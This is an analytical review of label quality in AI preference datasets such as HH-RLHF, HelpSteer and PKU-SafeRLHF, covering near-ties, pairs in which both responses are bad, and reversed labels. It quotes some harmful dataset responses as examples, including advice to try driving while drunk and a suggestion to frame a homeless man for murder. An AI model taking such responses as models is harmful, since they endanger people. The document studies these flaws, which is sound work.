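Reward scores cannot replace labels like these. Revel and colleagues also scored the dataset with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that had HH-RLHF in its training data. Both scores were negative in 53% of pairs and both were positive in 28%. The 53% figure does not show that most pairs are bad, because a Bradley–Terry score of zero does not mark the boundary of acceptability. The two scores in a pair were usually very close, which is more informative. When Revel and colleagues read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the two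 responses apart.

The vote by eight reward models also suggests that many pairs are close. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the eight models were unanimous, for or against the label, on only 44% of HH-RLHF pairs. They split on about 51% of pairs in the helpful part and 70% in the harmless part. But pairs in the harmless part are often close because both responses are bad, so the helpful part is better evidence for pairs of good answers.

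### What people disagree about

If both responses would do, the choice between them depends on taste, and people with different tastes should disagree. The disputes that Zhang and colleagues sorted in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 fit this. Besides length, vague prompts and errors, the causes include many cases in which either answer could be right for someone:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
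|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | A prejudiced question met with a general reminder or a direct correction |
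| Safety | 16% | 0% | A request for ways to physically discipline a pet, answered or turned down |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | A garbled sum, attempted or declared impossible |

The percentages are shares of the disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues sampled, and annotators can disagree about one pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, length or a vague prompt. This doesn't prove that both responses were acceptable, since people can also disagree about the format of two wrong answers. But most annotators who disagree about headings presumably found no more serious problem.

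Some of these causes would be rarer in HH-RLHF. MultiPref includes prompts from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, which helps explain why refusals are such a common source of dispute in MultiPref. But GPT-4 Turbo labelled only 4.8% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF as refusals, and the same share of the rejected ones, so at most 4.8% of its pairs can contain two refusals. Anthropic's 2022 models more often tried to answer or changed the subject.

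Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These disagreements are hard to explain as near-ties, because an annotator who saw little difference could have recorded a slight preference. HelpSteer2's original public release left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not see how common such pairs were.

### Slight preferences in Nvidia's datasets

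Another way to find close pairs is to ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from three to five annotators per pair. Annotators could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or say that neither was valid. The team left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look closely at small differences.

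The researchers scored these answers from −3 to 3, with no zero. For each pair they kept the three most similar scores, averaged them and rounded the result. They also dropped the 10% of pairs for which even those three scores were far apart. The rest divided as follows, with the last row calculated from the reported totals:

| Overall preference | For the first response | For the second response | Total |
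|---|---|---|---|
| None (average rounds to 0) | – | – | 22% |
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 44.8% |

Annotators had at most a slight preference overall in 55% of pairs. Wang and colleagues excluded the pairs with an overall preference of zero because they thought such uncertain preferences might add noise to training. This left 7,118 pairs, about 43% of which had only a slight preference.

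Slight preferences also favoured the second response more often than stronger preferences did (56% compared with 52%). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators were more impressed by whatever they read last. Reading order fits the pattern better, because it should matter most when annotators see little difference between the responses, whereas stronger models should also have won more of the clear preferences.

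Nvidia's next dataset is more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its guidelines in full. They reserve "slightly better" for similarly appropriate responses whose difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference". They also tell annotators who think two responses are tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. A "slightly better" label can therefore mean a small improvement, a personal taste or a tie.

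Close calls were more common in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 than in its general, science and coding parts. Overall preferences in the multilingual part clustered around zero, as they had in HelpSteer2-Preference, while those in the other parts clustered around "better" in each direction. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that different companies managed the annotators, Translated for the multilingual part and Scale AI for the rest. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where close calls were common. The second is that the multilingual prompts were easier, which left less room for one model to do better than another. This is plausible, but HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3 also had different guidelines, so differences in the share of close pairs don't necessarily reflect differences in the responses.

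Even a score of zero is ambiguous. Nvidia's download page for HelpSteer3 defines it as "about the same", but annotators could not choose zero. The score arises only when votes for opposite responses roughly cancel out, as when two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second.

Software can hide these pairs. Nvidia's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which converts HelpSteer3 for DPO training, puts the first response in both the chosen and rejected columns when the overall preference is zero. The two rewards in the DPO loss are then always identical, so the pair has no effect on what the policy learns. The converted data omits the second response and any sign that annotators disagreed.

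### How forced choices hide good pairs

In HH-RLHF's public files, a choice between two good answers looks the same as a choice of a good answer over a terrible one. Chatbot Arena has tie votes and PKU-SafeRLHF has safety labels that help distinguish the two cases.

Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem, even when it is free to call a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave one the instructions used for Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot test, and counted how often it named a winner:

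| What annotators thought | Winner named, MultiPref | Winner named, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge found a winner in about half of the pairs that most people considered tied. When people strongly disagreed, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. Some judges are not allowed to declare a tie. Wang and colleagues trained language models to score HelpSteer3 pairs and instructed them to rank the two responses "strictly" even if they had given both the same helpfulness score.

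An audit can overcount reversed labels if its judge picks winners in tied pairs. Suppose that 22% of a dataset's pairs are true ties, the same share that had no overall preference in HelpSteer2-Preference, and that the judge picks a winner in half of them, or 11% of the dataset. If its choices were unrelated to the original labels, it would contradict half of those labels, and 5.5% of the dataset would look mislabelled.

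A judge's biases make this worse because they consistently push its choices in the same direction. In disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model score responses to vague questions out of 10. Those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. Many rejected responses in HH-RLHF ask for clarification, so an audit with a similar judge could underestimate how many of them are acceptable.

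### Taste or chance

Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreements over close pairs are useful information. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces to a 356-word one has not made a mistake, but preference training usually treats a minority vote as an error. If developers discard such pairs, a model has fewer chances to learn that users differ, and may use one style for everyone. Wang and colleagues, whose paper came out in the same month and shares three authors with Zhang's, instead dropped the zero pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference as possible noise.

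*HelpSteer2-Preference* also provides some evidence that close pairs are useful. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this to mean that comparisons can capture differences too fine for a five-point scale.

However, the method for combining votes could produce much of this consistency by chance. Suppose that annotators see no difference between two responses and choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. The overall score is nonzero only if the three votes the method keeps all agree. With three annotators, this happens 25% of the time. With four, at least three votes match 62.5% of the time, and the method keeps those three. With five, at least three votes always match. If about half of the pairs had three votes and the rest had four, random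 choices alone would give a figure close to 45.5%. Annotators had to explain their choices and surely had real reasons for some of them, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

A label in HH-RLHF usually rests on a single vote, so it looks the same whether nearly everyone would notice the difference between the responses, half of users would share the annotator's taste, or the annotator chose at random. A few more votes would help only a little. If people are evenly divided about a pair, four annotators will split two against two only 37.5% of the time, and they will all agree 12.5% of the time.

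A label can also reflect the annotation instructions. In HelpSteer3, annotators who saw a tie were supposed to choose the shorter response, so a model trained on those labels would learn Nvidia's tie-breaking rule. Across the whole dataset, however, the preferred responses were longer on average, by 3.6% in the multilingual part and 19.4% in the coding part. A model may therefore learn to favor shorter responses from close pairs and longer ones from clear pairs.

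If workers picked the longer of two good answers in 60% of several thousand pairs, with one vote per pair, that would be strong evidence that they preferred longer answers on average. It would not show whether 60% of workers always prefer longer answers or whether every worker picks the longer one 60% of the time. Distinguishing these requires knowing which worker made each choice, but HH-RLHF's public files contain only the two conversations.

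## Pairs in which both responses are bad

Two responses can also be hard to choose between because both are bad. This is most common in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which consists of red-teaming conversations and makes up about 26% of the dataset.

### Chosen responses in the harmless part

In 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues checked how many of the chosen responses in the harmless part were acceptable in themselves. They developed categories using 400 conversations, then hand-sorted the chosen responses from a random 10% of that part, about 4,200 conversations.

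| Category | Share | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refusals on safety grounds, and explanations of why the subject is harmful | A user calls old people a burden, and the response objects that this is unfair |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, repetition of the query, failure to understand it, and requests for more information | A user wants a list of perverse words, and the response is an unfilled placeholder |
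| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers to the provocation, and harmful opinions about minorities | A user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the response says where to buy a slave |

Fewer than one in eight chosen responses were what a developer would want a chatbot to write. Almost half of them were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a usable answer.

Chehbouni and colleagues required an acceptable response to refuse the provocation, and they did not question whether the worker's prompt was really harmful. Some prompts were harmless, such as one worker's question about whether time only flows forward, and a plain answer to that question fits none of the three categories well. They also counted a request for more information as a failure, although it can be a sensible reply to an odd question. Both choices probably make the dataset look a little worse than it is.

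The researchers labeled the conversations themselves, with one person reading each. When they annotated 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. For example, one reader found a lukewarm comment on Black Lives Matter harmful and another found it acceptable. The totals were similar, with 162 harmful responses in one reading and 170 in the other, so the overall shares are more reliable than the label on any single response. The second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one count in that set is wrong.

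### From the chosen response to the pair

The audit covered only the chosen responses, but the labels limit what the rejected ones can contain. If the labels are right, each rejected response is at least as harmful as the chosen one, so both responses are bad in the 43.7% of pairs where the chosen one is harmful. An unhelpful chosen response implies much less about the rejected one. Harmless gibberish, for example, could have been chosen over a dangerous reply, more gibberish or a polite refusal. The share of pairs in which both responses are bad could therefore be anywhere from 43.7% to 88.2%.

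One further assumption narrows this range. Take the pairs that combine a useless response with an acceptable refusal. Neither response is harmful, so a worker following the instructions had no reason to favour either, and each should end up as the chosen one about equally often. Acceptable responses are chosen in only 11.8% of all pairs. The pairs in which a useless response beat an acceptable one should therefore make up no more than 11.8% either, which gives

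$$P(\text{both bad}) \;\ge\; 0.437 + 0.445 - 0.118 = 0.764$$

If workers tended to prefer the sensible refusal, the share would be even higher. By this audit's standards, both responses are bad in about three quarters of the pairs in the harmless part, and these pairs make up 20% of HH-RLHF.

This calculation also assumes that the labels are right, but Yeh and colleagues found through relabelling that some labels in the harmless part are reversed too. The chosen response in a pair may therefore be harmful while the rejected one is a good refusal. Such pairs don't belong in the both-bad count, so 43.7% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of pairs with two harmful responses.

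In other cases the label is defensible, but both responses are bad. Chehbouni and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a supposed detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The chosen response suggests picking a homeless friend instead, and the rejected one suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

### Other counts of harm in HH-RLHF

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick the better response in each pair, or to say that no choice was possible if both were toxic or harmful. They discarded 903 of 2,307 test pairs (39%) from the harmless part as toxic, and 18 of 2,341 (0.8%) from the helpful part. One of the discarded chosen responses included the sentence "I think you need to get a new mom."

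The paper's definition of "toxic" is slightly unclear. The instructions to GPT-4 concern pairs in which both responses are harmful, while the main text applies the word to any pair with a toxic chosen response. The two definitions cover the same pairs if the labels are right. Either way, 39% is close to the 43.7% that human readers found in a different sample.

Liu and colleagues also discarded 634 of 76,256 training pairs, again 0.8%. These pairs probably came almost entirely from the helpful part of the dataset, because if a quarter had come from the harmless part, GPT-4 should have rejected nearly 8,000. The low rate is therefore not evidence that toxic pairs are rare in the full dataset.

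The figures from Revel and colleagues' audit are harder to reconcile with these. If 43.7% of the chosen responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF are harmful, they make up about 11.6% of all chosen responses in the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled only 5.8% of all chosen responses as not harmless. Even if all of those were in the harmless part, they would make up 22% of the chosen responses there.

Much of the gap probably arises because GPT-4 Turbo was asked to consider only harm to the user, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues counted any explicit answer to a provocation as harmful. The two audits do not conflict over useless responses. Human readers judged 44.5% of the chosen responses in the harmless part useless, which would be 11.8% of all chosen responses, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled 21.8% of all chosen responses unhelpful.

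A more recent count also found few pairs with two unsafe responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs for safety. The model judged the chosen response unsafe in 6.6% of pairs and the rejected response safe in 87.2%, which leaves 12.8% with an unsafe rejected response. The researchers kept the 8.0% of pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, so the other 4.8% must have had two unsafe responses.

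The harmless part contains only about 44,800 pairs, including its test set, so this sample must include helpful pairs too. The sample's percentages are close to those GPT-4 Turbo produced for the whole dataset, which suggests a similar mix of helpful and harmless pairs. If the mix is similar and all the pairs with two unsafe responses came from the harmless part, they would make up about 18% of that part.

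| Judge | Material | Finding | Share of the harmless part with two harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | About 4,200 chosen responses | 43.7% harmful | About 44%, if the labels are right |
| GPT-4, for Liu and colleagues | 2,307 test pairs | 903 discarded as toxic | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, for Revel and colleagues | All training responses, one at a time | 5.8% of chosen responses not harmless | At most 22% |
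| GPT-4o-mini, for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 49,388 pairs | 4.8% with two unsafe responses | About 18%, if the sample is representative |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but this affects the number of harmful pairs more than the number of both-bad pairs, because a muddled half-answer to a criminal's question is a poor response whether a judge calls it harmful or useless.

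Even in a harmlessness dataset, few pairs have a safe response chosen over a harmful one, and the count depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini put 8.0% of its sample in this category. *SAFER* (2025) used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, and found only about 1,300 such pairs among 161,000, or 0.8%.

### Safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF

According to *CourtGuard* (2026), each response's safety label in PKU-SafeRLHF depends on what the response does. A reply to a harmful prompt counts as safe if it avoids enabling the harm.

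*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) divides a version of the dataset with over 300,000 pairs by whether both responses are safe, only one is, or neither is. Only one response is safe in 51,166 pairs, at most 17% of the total. In the remaining 83% or more, both responses have the same safety label, but the paper doesn't report how many of these pairs are safe and how many are unsafe.

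GPT-4o-mini's results for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* provide such a split for 43,452 pairs. It found the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of them and the rejected response safe in 2.1%, and 16.0% passed the filter. The same subtraction as before gives all four combinations:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
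| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The share of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, about 16%, agrees well with the annotators' labels. The 82% figure is less certain because the sample is about a quarter the size of the full 2024 dataset and may not be typical of it. GPT-4o-mini also seems to have been strict. In the paper's example of a harmful chosen response, a user wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol, and the response, which the dataset's annotators had labelled safe, makes a confused remark about keeping the plate in the boot.

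*CourtGuard* describes a similar problem. It rechecked PKU-SafeRLHF under stricter rules about enabling harm, and the labels that changed were mostly borderline. Typically, the response had stated relevant facts in a neutral tone, which counted as help under the new rules. The share of pairs that the annotators themselves labeled unsafe–unsafe could therefore be well below 82%.

A high share of such pairs is still plausible because of how the dataset was made. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a deliberate choice to avoid chat models, which developers usually train to refuse dangerous requests. The responses came instead from three versions of Alpaca, a type of model trained to follow instructions. A model advertised as "uncensored" generated 14.0% of the prompts.

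Pairs of bad responses are also common in BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group that has a safety label for each response too. Chehbouni and colleagues report that its annotators considered 45% of the preferred responses harmful, close to the 43.7% in HH-RLHF. A classifier trained on the HH-RLHF audit labelled 19% of the harmless BeaverTails conversations unhelpful.

Researchers who need clear examples often remove these pairs. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) discards every pair in PKU-SafeRLHF whose responses have the same safety label. Every chosen response in the remaining data is safe, but the data no longer shows how rarely the original models produced a safe response.

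### "Both are bad" votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons as options for visitors who are unsure which answer is better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,795,852 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 17.0% were for "both are bad", 18.7% were for a tie, and 64.3% were for one of the two answers.

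*RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena that ran for four days at a conference and online, had lower shares. It kept 1,291 votes after removing careless ones. Voters called both answers bad in 129 (10.0%) and declared a tie in 159 (12.3%). The models were newer, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the votes were few and came from a specialised crowd.

Turning the larger set of votes into preference pairs and keeping only those with a winner discards about 305,000 "both are bad" votes. These include the prompts that neither model could handle, which a developer would most want to know about. The remaining pairs make the models look more capable than they were. Dropping the ties also removes many pairs of good answers, so a developer can no longer tell from the data which prompts were easy for both models.

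The pairs that remain can also contain two bad answers. Some visitors who find both answers poor will name the slightly better one the winner instead of rejecting both. The share of pairs in which visitors considered both answers bad is therefore probably above 17.0%.

Counting the votes as ties keeps the conversations but loses their meaning. *CoArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but treats it as half a win for each side when it calculates ratings. If $m$ is the difference between the two ratings, the loss for such a vote is

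$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

This is smallest at $m = 0$, so the vote pulls the two ratings together. A tie between two excellent agents has the same effect. *CoArena*'s stored label at least lets someone separate the two cases later.

The share of "both are bad" votes also depends on when people voted. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed since release and found that the share for the same two models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Across all votes, the share rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last.

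Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please. Harder questions could produce the same pattern. The vote log contains no text from the prompts or answers, so the researchers could control for difficulty only through tags such as "complexity" and "problem solving". But higher standards are the better explanation, because the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and 1.90 points when the researchers compared each voter's votes over time.

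The same may be true of the audits, because someone who reads HH-RLHF after years of using better chatbots is likely to find more responses useless than a crowdworker did in 2022. This probably affects the unhelpful category more than the harmful one, because suggesting someone to frame for murder was as unacceptable in 2022 as it is now.

### Wrong answers to mathematics questions

Voters and crowdworkers can reject a bad response only if they notice the problem. Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, using search engines where needed. The experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such a voter may well pick a winner even when both answers are false.

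Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, looked for this kind of error in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o to select mathematics questions without ethical complications and drew 50 at random. Three people checked the chosen answers and found that more than 40% were wrong.

The sample is small. If the count was 21 out of 50, the lowest consistent with the reported result, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 56%. The result also covers only mathematics, where 2022 models were especially weak, so it isn't an error rate for factual answers in general or for the whole dataset.

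Nor does a wrong chosen answer mean that the rejected one is wrong too, since a confident explanation with a mistake in it can beat a correct answer. Góral and colleagues print three flawed pairs:

| Question | Chosen response | Rejected response | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of 9 | 3.16 | 3 | Reversed label |
| Solve $23z + 3 = 10$ | 0.7 | 2.6 | Both bad (the answer is about 0.30) |
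| 27 + 10 | Claims to be a smartphone that can't do maths | Much the same | Both bad |

The 40% therefore combines both-bad pairs with reversed labels, and the published figures do not separate them.

Góral and colleagues also tested whether people object when every option is wrong. Fifty volunteers took an arithmetic quiz with two options per question and a text field for other answers. Both options were wrong in three of the 30 questions. According to the paper, more than 80% of the volunteers had trouble with these. Its detailed figures are inconsistent, since an average of 2.02 correct out of three is impossible if 14 people got none right and 15 got two. Still, some volunteers picked a wrong option when they could have written the correct sum. Annotators given a "both are bad" button would probably also pick one of the responses in some bad pairs instead of using the button.

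### Relative labels and absolute uses

These counts don't prove that the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Bai and colleagues asked workers to compare two responses and did not claim that the better one would be good. If the labels are read only as comparisons, the 43.7% figure measures how badly Anthropic's early models behaved under attack, and the dataset is still a sound record of which response was worse.

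The votes on Chatbot Arena partly support this defence. In 2024, users voted "both are bad" more often on unchanged models, but the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. Judgements of which answer is better seem to stay valid longer than judgements of whether an answer is good enough. The Bradley–Terry loss also uses only the comparison, so a reward model can learn something true from the ranking of two bad responses.

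The defence fails when developers use the chosen response by itself, as they commonly do before preference training begins. Both Chehbouni and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe a first stage in which a model learns to imitate the chosen responses. For one pair, the usual loss at that stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses leaves out the rejected ones, so a response that was merely less harmful than another becomes an example to copy. This applies to more than 40% of the examples in the harmless part of HH-RLHF.

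Using chosen responses as a benchmark causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that people preferred their best models' responses to the chosen ones 80% of the time, but they had first removed the pairs they considered toxic. On the unfiltered harmless part, a model could score well just by producing responses better than gibberish.

Even when training uses only the comparison, a both-bad pair contains no example of the behaviour developers want. A model can learn from the two replies about framing a homeless man that one is worse, but neither reply contains a refusal. Góral and colleagues point to a remedy Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models, which was to let annotators write their own answer when they found the existing ones unsatisfactory.

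## Pairs in which the rejected response is the better one

In one pair from HH-RLHF's test set, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The chosen response suggests trying to drive first, as a test. The rejected response advises against driving if the user feels drunk, and offers to call an Uber. Song and colleagues give this pair as an example of a reversed label.

It is much harder to say how common such labels are. One audit found fewer than 1% of labels reversed and another found 27.5%, while some new judges have disagreed with the original labels more than 40% of the time. Much of this variation arises because the audits counted different things, and a second judge who slightly prefers the rejected response has not necessarily found a mistake.

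### GPT-4's second choices

In 2024, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between the two responses in each pair four times, without giving it the worker's label. They counted a label as reversed if GPT-4 picked the rejected response at least three times. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Subset | Pairs | GPT-4 agreed | GPT-4 reversed | Split two–two | Toxic | Identical or empty | Share reversed |
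|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 76,256 | 51,714 | 20,938 | 2,368 | 634 | 602 | 27.5% |
| Harmless test | 2,307 | 799 | 485 | 116 | 903 | 4 | 21.0% |
| Helpful test, initial model | 2,341 | 1,706 | 539 | 72 | 18 | 6 | 23.0% |
| Helpful test, screened responses | 2,746 | 1,764 | 827 | 104 | 19 | 32 | 30.1% |
| Helpful test, RLHF models | 1,134 | 584 | 479 | 60 | 6 | 5 | 42.2% |
| Mixed test | 5,103 | 3,475 | 1,376 | 175 | 39 | 38 | 27.0% |

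The 27.5% figure almost certainly describes only the first two helpful batches of HH-RLHF, without the harmless part or the responses from RLHF models. The training set has few toxic pairs, which suggests that it comes from the helpful part. Liu and colleagues describe the mixed test set as a mixture of all four kinds of test data, but it has only 39 toxic pairs, while the harmless subset alone has 903. The first two helpful subsets together have 5,087 pairs, with 3,470 agreements, 1,366 reversals and 37 toxic pairs, which almost exactly matches the mixed set. The training set has nearly the same proportions.

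By coincidence, this hardly changes the total. Across the four separate test subsets, GPT-4 reversed 2,330 of 8,528 labels, or 27.3%.

In the helpful part, GPT-4 reversed 23% of labels on responses from Anthropic's initial model, 30% on responses screened by a reward model, and 42% on responses from models that had gone through RLHF. Its two–two splits also rose across these subsets, from 3.1% to 3.8% to 5.3% of pairs. This is probably because the responses became better and more alike, not because the workers became so much worse at the task. Later models may also have learned to make mistakes that the workers didn't notice.

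The harmless subset has the lowest share of reversals only because so many of its pairs dropped out as toxic. GPT-4 reversed 38% of the 1,284 pairs on which it reached a verdict. Liu and colleagues told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the workers had marked only which response was more harmful. Both could therefore be correct when a worker rejected a useful answer with one risky detail in favour of harmless nonsense and GPT-4 chose the useful answer.

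Two features of the method make the totals less reliable. According to the printed instructions, the chosen response always came first in GPT-4's prompt. Language models often favour a response because of its position, and asking four times in the same order repeats that bias. This could have made the count too high or too low. GPT-4 also could call a tie only if both responses were harmful. If it slightly favoured one of two good answers, it would probably pick that one all four times, and a slight preference would look like a strong one.

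### Votes by reward models

For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins for every training pair. The average was below zero for about 25% of pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. This is close to the 25.77% of labels that fewer than half of the eight models supported in the audit by Yeh and colleagues.

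Wang, Zheng and colleagues then sorted a separate validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 relabel it in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest margins. So when ten reward models strongly prefer the rejected response, GPT-4 usually does too.

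A margin just below zero doesn't show that a pair is mislabeled. In one pair with a margin near zero, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they want. The average margin was 0.0027. If it had been −0.0027, the pair would have been part of the 25% with negative margins, but neither response would have been clearly better.

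### From disagreement to error

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues compare with 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled training data for OpenAI. The 37% disagreement rate would be the crowdworkers' error rate only if the researchers were always right and every pair had a better response.

Suppose that a share $t$ of pairs are toss-ups, on which any two judges agree half of the time. On the rest, the worker is wrong with probability $a$ and the second judge with probability $b$, independently. The expected disagreement is then

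$$D = \frac{t}{2} + (1-t)\big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big]$$

Very different datasets can have the same $D$. The table gives three extreme interpretations of three disagreement rates. One of the rates comes from an experiment, described below, in which 50 people relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Second judge | Disagreement | Labels wrong if the second judge is perfect | Labels wrong if both judges are equally fallible | Toss-ups if nobody makes mistakes |
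|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, helpful training pairs | 27.5% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 55% |
| Anthropic's researchers | 37% | 37% | 24.5% | 74% |
| 50 people in 2026 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 32.5% | 88% |

None of these readings is realistic, because some pairs are toss-ups and both judges make mistakes. But the 63% agreement alone is compatible with anything from none of the labels being reversed to more than a third. To narrow that range, auditors have to ask their judge for something stricter than a preference.

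### A judge that knew the label

The lowest estimate comes from *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 Turbo reviewed about 2,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF and found a "preference mismatch" in 18 of them (0.90%). Huang and colleagues conclude that the rankings in such datasets are generally accurate.

This figure is almost useless as an estimate of reversed labels because of the instructions GPT-4 Turbo was given. It had to check both the quality of the chosen response and the ranking of the two responses. If either was unsatisfactory, it had to name dishonesty, harm, lack of help, or the comparison as the main fault. The response about trying to drive after drinking is harmful, so GPT-4 Turbo could have filed that pair under harm, and the reversed label would then not have been counted. Another 388 pairs went into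 the first three categories. If all of those also had reversed labels, the total would be about 20%.

The published results are also inconsistent. The categories cover only 498 pairs, including 92 judged reasonable, but the percentages are shares of about 1,990 pairs. The paper doesn't explain the missing three quarters.

Huang and colleagues also told the model which response people had preferred and that the dataset's labels were made by hand. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already been given. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides some direct evidence that language models do this with HH-RLHF pairs. Wu had fifteen models choose between the responses in 200 pairs, then calmly told each model that it had picked the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu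 instead told the models that the other response was much better, the median model agreed 91% of the time.

Those models had already made their own choices, and a model that sees the label first could be easier to sway. But no audit has given the same judge the same pairs with and without the labels, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.9% and 27.5% comes from anchoring and how much from the one-fault rule.

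### Contradictions between neighbouring pairs

Song and colleagues, who published the most detailed audit in July 2026, looked for labels that contradict those on similar prompts. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then measured whether each neighbour made the pair's own label more or less believable:

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the conversation and both responses in random order. The researchers record the probability it gives to the response the worker chose.
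2. The model reads the same pair again, this time after seeing one neighbour and its label as an example.
3. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the neighbour's influence.

If $c_i$ is the worker's choice in pair $i$, $x_i$ is the conversation with both responses, and $n_j$ is neighbour $j$ with its label, the influence is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(c_i \mid n_j, x_i) - \log P(c_i \mid x_i)$$

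For example, if the model gives the worker's choice a 60% chance without the neighbour and a 20% chance with it, the influence is $\log(0.2/0.6) \approx -1.1$. Song and colleagues averaged the 15 influences for each pair. They then subtracted the mean for the surrounding pairs and divided by the standard deviation, so that each pair is compared only with others on the same topic.

The flagged pairs are the 8,500 with the most extreme scores in either direction, 5.3% of the training set. A very negative score means that the label seems ordinary until the model is shown how workers labelled similar pairs. A very positive score means that the model initially gives the worker's choice such a low probability, typically about 2.5%, that almost any example raises it. Filters that looked at one pair at a time missed over 99% of a group of confirmed errors with negative scores.

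Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had counted most strongly against it. For the drunk driver, this was a pair in which a user wanted to cheat their way out of a drink-driving charge and the worker chose the refusal. In Gemini's comparison, only one of the two labels favoured safety.

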